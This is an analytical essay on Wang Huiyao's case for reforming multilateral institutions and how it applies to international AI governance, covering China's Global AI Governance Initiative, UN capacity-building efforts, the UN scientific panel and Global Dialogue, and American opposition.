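# Wang Huiyao on multilateral and UN-centred governance of artificial intelligence

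## Wang Huiyao and the case for reforming multilateral institutions

Wang Huiyao, who writes in English as Henry Huiyao Wang, is president of a Beijing think tank that he co-founded, the Center for China and Globalization (CCG). Wang argues for multilateral governance, in which many states make rules through shared institutions that are in principle open to all of them. Wang thinks that the existing institutions have fallen behind the world they are supposed to govern and need reform, and that the United Nations remains the main source of their legitimacy.

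Most of this argument concerns trade, finance and the balance of power, but it bears on artificial intelligence because governments are now building international institutions for it almost from nothing. The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the UN Secretary-General formed an advisory body on AI in the same month, and 29 states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. The founders of any such body have to get enough states to agree without waiting for all of them, a problem Wang has written about in relation to older institutions.

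### Wang's career and the dispute over CCG

Wang worked as an official in China's foreign trade ministry, studied in Canada and Britain, and later served as Quebec's chief trade representative in Hong Kong, a post mentioned in The Wire China's *Henry Huiyao Wang on How China Views the Trade War* (2025). He founded CCG in 2008 with Mabel Lu Miao, now its secretary-general. In 2015 he became a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Wilson Center's *Huiyao Wang*, a speaker's biography. Counsellors advise the government and are distinct from state councillors, who are senior members of it. Optica's *Huiyao Wang*, another speaker's biography, now lists him as a former counsellor with positions in several organisations under the commerce and foreign ministries. He also writes a column for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper.

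Critics dispute CCG's independence from the Chinese Communist Party, largely because of Wang's ties to the United Front Work Department, the party organ that cultivates support among people outside the party, in China and abroad. Wang once sat on an expert committee that advised the department. He was also a vice-president of the Western Returned Scholars Association, an organisation for Chinese people who have studied abroad, which the department oversees. In 2018 the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, invited Wang to a panel on Chinese influence operations, and Marco Rubio, then a US senator, asked the institute to disclose his ties to the department. CCG also belongs to an alliance of think tanks, coordinated by the party's International Department, that supports the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In a 2015 press release CCG named a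 committee of the scholars' association as one of its initiators. It withdrew the statement in 2023, saying its staff had claimed the link to help a private think tank survive under China's strict legal requirements.

CCG is registered as a non-governmental organisation, and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, described it in 2024 as private and without official government affiliation. CCG also has special consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter that CCG publishes. Wang told The Wire China that most of CCG's money comes from businesspeople, multinationals and other private sources, and that his advisory work for the United Front concerned returning students and lasted three or four years. He also said he is not a Communist Party member. He belongs to the Jiusan Society, one of eight minor parties that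 operate under Communist leadership.

Wang said in the same interview that CCG's events and books appear without censorship. But in 2021, after scholars at a CCG event criticised China's external propaganda, posts about the event began to disappear from Chinese media. Censors have also suppressed some of CCG's reports inside China. In 2020, nationalists attacked Wang online as a traitor for supporting easier permanent residency for foreigners. These episodes are probably better evidence that CCG has views of its own than Wang's assurance is, though they also suggest that it has little room to express them. Where Wang's writing agrees with official policy, the agreement alone does not show whether he is following the government, advising it or simply shares its views.

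### The argument for reform

Wang's *It's time for global governance to reflect the new realities*, a South China Morning Post column from early 2026, starts with that year's Munich Security Report, which described the post-1945 order as "under destruction". Wang thinks the order was already outdated. Its architects designed it for a world of two rival blocs, and American predominance later sustained it. Since then, economic weight has shifted towards Asia, emerging economies account for a rising share of growth and trade, and middle powers increasingly act independently.

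The problems have changed as well. Wang describes institutions built for a world of "steel, grain and territorial sovereignty" that now have to deal with data flows, artificial intelligence, cross-border platforms, the atmosphere and integrated capital markets. This complaint is separate from the one about power and needs a separate remedy. More seats for developing countries would make an institution fairer, but even a perfectly representative one could still fail to govern a technology that private companies develop and sell across borders. Wang comes close to this point when he observes that governance remains centred on states while risk and economic value increasingly cross borders and sectors. But all the reforms he then proposes concern institutions whose members are states.

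After this diagnosis, Wang describes how states already cooperate issue by issue. Two governments may work together on semiconductor security and disagree about climate finance, or coordinate at sea while competing over industrial subsidies. Much of this is minilateral cooperation, in which a small group of states acts on one issue without waiting for universal agreement. Wang compares the larger pattern to the Three Kingdoms period, when three rival states divided China. In his account, the United States, China and the European Union each anchor networks of trade, finance and technology standards, and middle powers act as brokers and coalition builders.

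Wang cites American threats to Greenland's territorial integrity, talk of Canada as the 51st state, and doubts about NATO as evidence that the old blocs are loosening. These are all examples of American conduct, and he offers no Chinese ones. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US trade representative, gave one at an event that CCG held alongside the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2026. In CCG's (2026) transcript, Froman grants that American export controls may look like a weapon to China, and says that China's licensing regime for critical mineral exports showed everyone else the same thing. By his account, both powers have damaged the trust that shared institutions depend on, and a reform that only reduced American influence would leave part of the problem in place.

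### The CPTPP as Wang's example

Wang's main illustration is a trade agreement, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). Twelve Pacific states, led by the United States, signed its predecessor, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, in 2016. The United States withdrew the next year, and the other eleven kept most of the text and brought it into force among themselves at the end of 2018. Members cut tariffs on one another's goods and accept common rules on subjects such as state-owned companies and electronic commerce.

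Wang concludes that middle powers took over an instrument of American economic strategy and turned it into an agreement held together by mutual interest and economic standards, with little role for ideology. The pact has also attracted others. Wang's description of Britain as still joining is out of date, since it became a member in December 2024. China applied in 2021, and the EU has sought closer engagement.

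The example supports the modest claim that a demanding agreement can survive the departure of its largest member. It is weaker evidence that middle powers can create such an agreement, because the eleven remaining members inherited a text written largely by American negotiators. Trade also suits small coalitions, because members of a trade pact gain access to one another's markets and can withhold it from outsiders, which gives states a reason to join. If a group of states agreed to restrict risky uses of AI, its members would give up the benefits of those uses, while outsiders would share in the safety.

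### From making rules to implementing them

Wang writes that for decades the main achievement of global institutions was to create norms, such as trade liberalisation, financial standards, environmental accords and human rights conventions. He argues that they must now shift from making rules to implementing them. He does not explain who would check compliance or what would follow a breach, the points on which states usually resist. His advice also suits trade better than AI. Governments could apply the large body of agreed trade law more faithfully, but they have agreed few binding international rules on AI, so much of the rule-making there is still to come.

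Wang proposes a reform for each of three institutions. One is the G20, the forum of the largest advanced and emerging economies, which currently has no permanent secretariat. He wants governments to make it a more formal institution for steering economic coordination, because its membership reflects the distribution of economic weight better than that of narrower groupings.

Wang wants the core mechanisms of the World Trade Organization (WTO) working again, most obviously dispute settlement. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. In 2020 a group of members that included the EU and China set up an interim arrangement to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. Wang treats such an arrangement as proof that governments still value a system based on rules. Froman was much less hopeful at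 CCG's Munich event of 15 February 2025, a year before the column. In Pekingnology's *Transcript*, he says that China took full advantage of an open trading system while its own economic reforms stalled, and that the United States will not go on living by the WTO's rules. If Froman is right, repairing the appeals body would not be enough, because the American objection is to the rules themselves.

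Wang calls reform of the UN "imperative". He proposes wider representation in its key decision-making bodies, a stronger voice for developing countries, and agencies that can handle newer subjects such as digital governance and climate coordination. He does not say which countries should gain seats or whether the five permanent members of the Security Council should keep their vetoes.

### What Wang has said about AI

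Wang mentions AI only once in the column, as one of several problems that have outgrown the old system. His call for UN agencies to modernise for digital governance is the closest he comes to a proposal on AI.

Wang's other statements from 2025 and 2026 are also short. When he opened the Munich event of 15 February 2025, he noted that 61 countries had signed a declaration at that month's AI summit in Paris to create an inclusive and sustainable framework for governing AI. The remark, published in Pekingnology, ends a passage on possible cooperation between China, the United States and Europe. Wang did not say what the framework should contain. The declaration was not binding, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

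In the interview with The Wire China, published on 18 May 2025, Wang discussed AI only as an economic matter. He said that the United States dominates AI and other high technology, and that 30 percent of its AI talent comes from China. He predicted that American tariffs would in the long run raise China's share of world trade, including trade in AI chips, electric cars and solar panels. He also cited the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the spread of AI through Chinese hospitals and factories as signs that China's economy was recovering.

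Wang's opening remarks at Munich on 14 February 2026 were about global value chains, the production networks that span many countries, and did not mention AI by name. He asked what practical frameworks, such as early risk warnings or aligned national rules, could keep critical minerals and technologies as "engines of growth, rather than triggers for conflict". The question applies to advanced chips, though Wang does not make that connection in CCG's transcript.

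The risks Wang names in these statements are political and economic: digital fragmentation, insecure supply chains, sanctions, and rivalry between great powers. He does not name a danger specific to AI, such as criminal misuse or the loss of human control over a system. The Chinese government has been more definite about institutions. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, it described the UN as the main channel for governing AI. That description is compatible with Wang's general view of the UN, but it comes from the government, not from him.

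### UN legitimacy without universal consensus

Wang calls the UN "the core source of international legitimacy". In the same column he welcomes coalitions that can cooperate where there is no universal consensus. This raises the question of why states need the UN if they can cooperate in small groups.

One answer is that legitimacy never depended on unanimity. The UN owes its standing to having almost every state as a member, and its General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote. A small group could therefore do the practical work, as long as it kept to principles the wider membership had accepted and stayed open to new members. Wang does not set out this division of labour, but the interim arrangement at the WTO comes close to it. Its participants apply WTO law and use an arbitration procedure from the WTO's own agreements, and any other WTO member may join.

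The CPTPP fits less well. Its authority comes from the consent of its members, and the UN had no part in creating it. A new applicant has to accept the existing rules and win the agreement of every current member, so a small group still decides by consensus and any one of them can keep an applicant waiting. China was still not a member when Wang wrote. Wang says that middle powers have realised they "cannot just be rule takers", but a country that joins a coalition late has to accept rules that others made. For a poor country with few diplomats and a small market, cooperation issue by issue could easily mean less influence than one vote among 193 in the General Assembly.

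Coalitions can also disagree with one another. If two groups of states adopted incompatible standards for testing AI systems, both could claim to be acting on UN principles, and Wang does not indicate who would decide between them. Even a broad coalition may also lack an important member. The Paris declaration had 61 signatories, but the country that Wang calls dominant in AI was not among them. A tariff agreement still benefits its members when a large economy stays out, but rules for AI may achieve much less if they do not reach the companies that build the most capable systems.

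Amending the UN Charter requires the support of two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five can block a change in the Council's membership. Wang seems to accept that the great powers have to move first. He told The Wire China that the United States and China, which by his figures each pay more than 20 percent of the UN's budget, could discuss how to maintain the organisation and how to reform the WTO, and he proposed a UN peace summit of the permanent members with the EU and Ukraine. That order may well be realistic, but it would leave the developing countries, whose voice Wang wants to strengthen, waiting for the largest powers to settle terms.

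## China's Global AI Governance Initiative and help for developing countries

Chinese President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit in Beijing attended mostly by developing countries, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (China's Mission to the UN, 2023).

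Britain was about to hold a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November (*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a 2026 report by the American research institute MIRI). The British government had chosen the dangers of the most advanced AI models as the main subject. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, but it had already published a position that gave development as much weight as safety. The timing suggests that China did not want the first large international discussion of AI to start only from Britain's agenda.

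### The text of October 2023

The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has a short preamble and eleven paragraphs of recommendations, which are not binding on anyone, including China.

The initiative's central claim is that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of its size, power or political system. China therefore opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, along with technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China the day before Xi spoke. This equal right mainly protects countries from obstruction and does not oblige anyone to supply poor countries with chips or money. The last paragraph separately calls for assistance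 to developing countries, to narrow the gap both in AI and in the ability to govern it.

In that paragraph, China also calls for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice, and supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on creating an international institution to govern AI. This commits China only to discussions, and the text does not specify what powers the institution would have or whether it could inspect anything.

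On safety, China recommends testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, with different rules for different tiers and categories. Developers should make their systems more predictable and easier to explain, keep them under human control at all times, and build them so that people can review, monitor and trace what they do. Governments should cooperate against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and major countries should be prudent about military AI. Most governments could accept all of this, partly because the text does not define the levels of risk or specify who carries out the tests. Countries could therefore apply quite different standards and still claim to follow it.

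The paragraph on sovereignty is more contentious. It says that companies providing AI abroad should obey local laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs and "social systems". A small country that buys all its AI from foreign companies has good reason to want such a rule, but a government can also use it to deflect questions about its own conduct, such as its use of AI for surveillance or censorship. The text calls for privacy and non-discrimination, and lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. However, it never uses the term "human rights", which would have connected these commitments to existing treaties and to the UN bodies that review how states comply with them.

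### Wang's argument and the official one

Wang does not mention the Initiative or the capacity-building programme in his 2025 and 2026 statements on AI, so the government's framing and reasons cannot be attributed to him. In his early 2026 South China Morning Post column, however, he calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and gives the UN a central place, as the Initiative does.

Wang and the Initiative differ on consensus. China recommends "consensus-based decision-making" and a gradual approach in the Initiative, whereas Wang welcomes coalitions that act without universal consensus. The positions do not quite contradict each other, because China objects to groups that hold other countries back, and Wang has in mind coalitions that others can join or at least deal with. Still, a government that took the Initiative literally would wait for broad agreement in cases where Wang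 would let a smaller group go ahead.

Wang wants developing countries to have more say mainly because their economic weight has outgrown their place in international institutions. In *China-led SCO is a critical salve*, a 2025 column in the South China Morning Post, he adds that the UN is paralysed and that regional organisations can help sustain the global order in the meantime. His example is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping that includes China, Russia, India and several Central Asian states, which he presents as a supplement to the UN, not a replacement. In *Middle powers are taking up the mantle of multilateral leadership*, published in the same newspaper on 25 March 2026, he observes that the post-war system rested on American support and argues that countries committed to economic integration are moving forward without it.

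These arguments support including countries that have become too important to leave out. They work well for India, Brazil or Indonesia, but much less well for Gambia, whose share of world trade is tiny. The Chinese government instead mostly argues that poor countries are falling behind in AI and that others should help them. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) warn against treating all countries in the Global South alike, and put Pacific and Caribbean island states in a category of their own. An institution could follow Wang's advice by giving more weight to the largest emerging economies and still leave those island states with about the same influence as before.

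### The General Assembly resolution

China turned the Initiative's last paragraph into a non-binding UN resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. The United States supported it, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Assembly adopted in March 2024.

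In the resolution, member states express concern that the AI divide is widening, and name poor digital infrastructure and a shortage of skills as fundamental obstacles. They encourage richer countries to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology has to consent. They set no targets and commit no money. The resolution does not cover military AI.

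The negotiated text differs from China's own in ways relevant to scrutiny. It refers repeatedly to human rights, starting with the Universal Declaration, and does not use the word "sovereignty", although it calls for helpers to respect each country's "needs, policies and priorities". The Initiative recommended open-source AI without reservation, while the resolution notes potential risks as well as benefits. China therefore accepted language it had left out of its own document to get a text that everyone could support. This is some evidence for Wang's view that the UN confers a legitimacy for which governments will make concessions.

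Although the resolution was about helping developing countries, its wording also helped China in a dispute with the United States. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day the Assembly adopted it, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told reporters that American policy did not foster such an environment. He was objecting to a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier, which would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing.

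Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The Assembly's members supported a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation", a much older and less disputed function, but did not extend this to governing AI.

### The Action Plan and the Group of Friends

In September 2024 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN meeting in New York. Wang Yi's *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024) groups ten actions under five headings:

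- **Infrastructure:** building AI and digital infrastructure with other countries.
- **Industry:** joint research on AI models, applications in local industries and open-source communities.
- **Training:** short and medium-term courses, including ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.
- **Data:** language resources and data infrastructure that reflect more of the world's cultures.
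- **Safety:** exchanges on how governments test, certify and regulate AI.

The ten workshops and seminars are the only commitment in the speech with both a number and a deadline. For infrastructure, which costs far more, Wang Yi said only that China was ready to work with other countries. CGAIG, an AI governance research centre at Fudan, lists sovereign equality first among the five principles behind the plan. Wang Yi made a similar point when he told the meeting that judging by one's own values alone "would only create division and obstacles". That objection would apply to an American attempt to impose liberal standards on everyone, but also to a foreign researcher who asked what a government was doing with a Chinese surveillance system.

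Wang Yi proposed a Group of Friends to carry the work forward. At the UN, this is an informal group of states that meet to promote a subject, with no power to bind anyone. China and Zambia launched this one at UN headquarters on 3 December 2024, before representatives of more than 80 countries and several UN agencies, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reported that the United States, Britain and France attended, so the launch drew countries from more than one bloc. Their attendance does not show that they joined the group, since diplomats often go to such events to find out what is happening.

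Lingua Sinica, which analyses Chinese political language, is suspicious of the name "group of friends". It argues that in the Communist Party's diplomatic vocabulary, a "friend" is usually expected to accommodate China's core interests. Chinese diplomats may well hope for this, but the name alone is weak evidence because "group of friends" is also a standard UN term that many other governments use.

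A second meeting, on 6 May 2025, drew over 100 representatives from more than 70 countries and international organisations, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025). Fu (2025) told the meeting, in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, that China and Zambia had sent questionnaires to the wider UN membership in April to ask what countries wanted from the group. He called the feedback encouraging but did not describe it.

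### What China has delivered

China and the UN Secretariat held the first workshop in Shanghai within two months of the resolution, with participants from nearly 40 countries. By early May 2025, Fu counted two seminars, one in Shanghai and one in Beijing, with over 180 participants in total from more than 40 countries. The official second workshop opened at Tsinghua University in Beijing a few days later. Zhao (2025) reports in *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* that it lasted six days and brought together 37 representatives of 35 developing countries. A third opened in Shanghai that October, according to *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

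The first workshop took place before Wang Yi made his promise, so it does not count towards the ten. That leaves at most three of these events, the Beijing seminar that Fu counted and the second and third workshops. China may have held others, since more than one ministry runs courses. The science ministry hosted a two-week programme in Shanghai in April 2026 for 21 people from 12 countries, including Pakistan, Ethiopia and Gambia, according to CGAIG (2026). That course came after the deadline, but it shows that training can take place outside the foreign ministry's numbered series.

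Attendance figures are a poor measure of results. It would be more useful to know whether the officials went home and wrote a procurement rule, tested a system or trained their colleagues. The closest evidence of this kind is a yearly collection of cooperation projects from China's state planning agency. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes the third edition, which contains ten case studies from a wider range of countries than before. The agency chose the cases to showcase China's work, so they can show that some projects exist but not how the typical one turned out.

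In July 2026 Xi made a much larger promise of 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that China will also set up centres for applying AI with regional organisations, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training is connected with the new World AI Cooperation Organization. A thousand places a year would require about 27 courses the size of the one at Tsinghua, so China would have to greatly expand the programme or move much of it online.

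### A seat in rule-making and access to the technology

Nearly everything China has delivered so far is training. A week of classes does not provide the computing power, data or financing that Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, described as the problem in May 2026. Zambia co-leads the programme. Milambo also said capacity-building is a partnership, not a transfer, and should follow countries' own development priorities, according to CNIPA's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*.

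Access to AI is different from a say in its rules. A country with cheap models, a new data centre and trained engineers could still have to accept technical standards that others wrote, and a vote in every UN meeting on AI would not give it the computing power to run a health service's chatbot. In 2024 the General Assembly's members called for both technical help and "meaningful participation and representation" in forums on AI governance. The five headings of the Action Plan are almost entirely about access. Policy exchanges might help officials to negotiate better, but they do not give any country a new vote.

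Even countries with a seat may have little influence. CISS's *Global South, Middle Powers, and the Emerging Order of AI Governance* (2026), a podcast from a security institute at Tsinghua, begins by noting that the guest lists of AI summits have grown steadily since Bletchley. Its host asks whether developing countries and middle powers now shape the rules or merely take part in an agenda that others have set. The same could be asked about a group whose programme China proposed, largely pays for and mostly hosts. As co-leader, Zambia has some influence over the agenda, and other countries could comment through the questionnaires, but the published record shows no case in which Zambia's role or the questionnaires changed what China offered.

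### Markets, influence and the reply

The most common criticism is that China gains customers and allies from the programme. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research centre, expects China to keep turning to the Global South for collaboration and business, and links Chinese policy to a fear of isolation from the world's economy and technology. Tao (2025), in *South-South cooperation*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, describes China's capacity-building as part of a contest with the United States for influence and markets. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Shinan Hao, who teaches international relations in Shanghai, compares the programme with the Belt and Road Initiative, which widened China's reach through ports, railways and telecommunications. Hao suggests China could widen its reach again if open-source cooperation leads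 to new infrastructure across the developing world.

China's appeals for openness also serve its own interests. In The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published by an Australian security think tank, the law professor Henry Gao points out that China wants access to foreign models, talent, chips and research. A norm against exclusive groups would help China get advanced chips long before it helped a developing country such as Zambia.

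All of this is plausible, and the commercial part is public, since the Action Plan includes industrial cooperation. The claim about diplomatic support is harder to test. Many developing countries sided with China at the UN long before it offered them AI courses, so their agreement now does not show that the courses won their support.

The reply to doubts about China's motives is that developing countries need the help regardless. The General Assembly described their shortage of infrastructure and skills in a text that the United States also accepted. UN officials describe the problem similarly. In the United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*, one official thanked the Chinese government for supporting a course for Africa and Asia-Pacific, then discussed the difficulties developing countries face with AI. UN News (2026) reported the call that "every nation needs a seat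 at the table" and described the UN's newest AI bodies as a way to share expertise and give developing countries a stronger voice.

A country without its own models or data centres will depend on foreign suppliers, and refusing Chinese help may only mean depending on American companies. Cai and Guan trace the problem to the concentration of capital and models in a few countries and large firms, an explanation that would apply to Chinese suppliers as much as to American ones. For the receiving country, the terms probably matter more than the supplier's motive: whether it can change suppliers later, keep control of its data, and let independent experts examine what it has bought. The emphasis on sovereignty helps with the first two because it supports a government's right to set conditions. It helps less with the third when the government does not want the system examined.

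## The UN advisory body, the Global Digital Compact and what followed

A UN expert group recommended arrangements for governing AI. Member states accepted part of its advice in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly then created a scientific panel and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules.

### The advisory body

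UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, three years after first proposing it. In *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the United Nations planned for up to 32 experts, but Guterres appointed 39, from governments, universities, civil society and companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They served in a personal capacity and could only give advice. Henshall (2023) pointed out in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that the body had little power itself, but that its advice could shape a future UN agency.

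*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, contains some of the best evidence for a UN role. The body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none.

The body made seven recommendations: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and concluded that one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. The report represents a majority consensus, so members did not have to agree with every point.

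### The Global Digital Compact

UN member states adopted the Compact without a vote in September 2024, as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. On AI, governments promised to set up the panel and the dialogue that the advisory body had recommended. They were more cautious about the fund and asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways of raising voluntary contributions.

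The Compact left open who would sit on the new panel and what the dialogue could produce. Rahimi-Midani (2025) reports in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that Costa Rica and Spain led months of difficult negotiations on these points. The General Assembly settled them by consensus on 26 August 2025, in a resolution that limits both bodies to non-military AI.

### The scientific panel

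The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, the General Assembly appoints them, and no country may have more than two. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) identifies the two from China as Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing. The Assembly approved the full list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, ending the consensus of the previous August.

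The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report, much as the UN's climate panel reviews climate science. It may describe evidence relevant to policy but may not tell governments what to do, and it has no right to demand information from companies or inspect their models. Guterres told the members that they would help decision-makers move from "competing claims to shared facts", in a speech the United Nations published. China Daily (2026) reported that the panel released a preliminary report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. Governments were due to discuss the report only days later, so a small foreign ministry would have had little time to study it.

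### The Global Dialogue and its first session

All 193 member states can take part in the Dialogue, together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. The United Nations (2026) describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Participants do not vote on rules, and the two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide by a digital rights organisation, notes that non-governmental groups have a formal role but still face barriers to taking part meaningfully.

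Governments launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 and held the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Their summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, lists over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Even on the lower count, well over twice as many countries attended as signed the 2025 Paris declaration.

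The session was well attended but created no obligations. The co-chairs recorded broad agreement on subjects for future work: narrowing the gaps between countries in access to AI, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. At a summit led by France the same summer, advanced economies made more specific commitments, such as building safety for children into AI products and adapting chatbots to the user's age. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes both meetings. The contrast fits Wang's point that smaller groups can act when universal agreement is out of reach, although the smaller group was again made up mostly of rich countries.

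The Dialogue also has no budget to distribute and cannot oblige anyone to contribute money. Guterres had asked in February for a voluntary fund of $3 billion to build AI capacity. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement to the session from an organisation of developing countries, calls for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress".

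Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still consider the meeting a rare opportunity when other routes to cooperation are narrowing. Guterres's speech to the Security Council on 24 November shows what it has yet to achieve. He asked governments to use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on minimum standards for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of evaluating risks, and to work towards a shared framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted the companies that build these systems to be accountable. The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027.

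### How Wang's case for the UN applies

In his early 2026 column and a longer essay on reforming the Security Council, *Beyond 1945*, Wang does not mention any of these bodies or argue for governing AI through the UN in particular. His reasons for preferring the UN are general, and applying them to AI is an inference.

In the essay, Wang writes that "no institution possesses greater legitimacy or global reach" than the UN, although none has a worse credibility problem. The UN's universal membership would let the 118 countries missing from the seven initiatives take part in AI governance without an invitation from a smaller group. Wang also worries about what happens if these countries are ignored, and quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who warned that countries in the Global South will turn their backs on the UN if they have no agency in it.

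The essay is much more specific than the column about who should have that agency. Wang proposes replacing the Security Council's ten rotating seats with 16 permanent associate seats, so that the Council's membership matches that of the G20, including the African Union and the EU. Overriding a single permanent member's veto would require the votes of both 15 of the 21 Council members and two-thirds of the General Assembly. Two permanent members acting together could still block a resolution.

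This plan would give Brazil, India and Indonesia a permanent place but do much less for small countries. Zambia could speak in the Council only through the African Union. Fiji, which can now stand for a rotating seat, could not get a seat under the plan. Its vote in the Assembly would count towards an override, but only after a permanent member had used its veto. The panel and the Dialogue are more open than the Council Wang proposes, partly because they decide little.

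In the column, Wang asks the UN to modernise its agencies for digital governance, but he does not name any agency or new power. The UN has done some of this. In 2025 it turned the office of its technology envoy into a permanent Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the panel gives it scientific expertise it had lacked. But in *Beyond 1945*, Wang applies a stricter test to the UN's past reforms, writing that changes such as the creation of UN Women improved how the organisation works "without altering who ultimately makes the most consequential decisions". The same is true of the new AI bodies, since companies and a few governments still decide which systems to build and release.

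### The American refusal

The United States is the most important opponent of governing AI through the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the United States was alone in pushing back, and read the speech as sceptical even of voluntary agreements. President Trump repeated the objection at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

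The existing bodies do not exercise "centralized control", since the panel may not make recommendations and the conference ends in a summary. The objection is stronger as a prediction, because Guterres wants common standards with independent oversight and the advisory body left room for an agency with enforcement powers. A government that dislikes where this could lead therefore has some reason to resist early.

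Wang's view that other countries can cooperate without American leadership is a partial reply. They could cooperate on training, shared research or rules for what their own governments buy, but hardly on safety standards for the most advanced models, many of which American companies develop under American law. Wang's proposed veto override would not help, because the General Assembly has no veto. A large majority already outvoted the United States on the panel's membership, and the vote did not make Washington more willing to follow the UN.

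### Doubts about China's motives

Other critics are less worried about the UN than about China's influence in it. In *Towards a UN with Chinese Characteristics*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Foot and Haug (2026) examine Beijing's priorities in multilateral bodies for signs of how a growing Chinese presence could change the UN. A sceptic could conclude that Beijing backs the UN partly because it expects to control it. Wong (2026) argues in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that countries that set technology standards gain a commercial lead over those that follow them, and sees China's diplomacy on UN frameworks as an attempt to gain that lead.

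Chinese officials consistently prefer the UN. At the launch of the Dialogue, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for sovereign equality and "equal decision-making", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). In Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide asked governments to uphold the UN as the main channel. This is the government's stated position, and it suits China because many developing countries vote with it.

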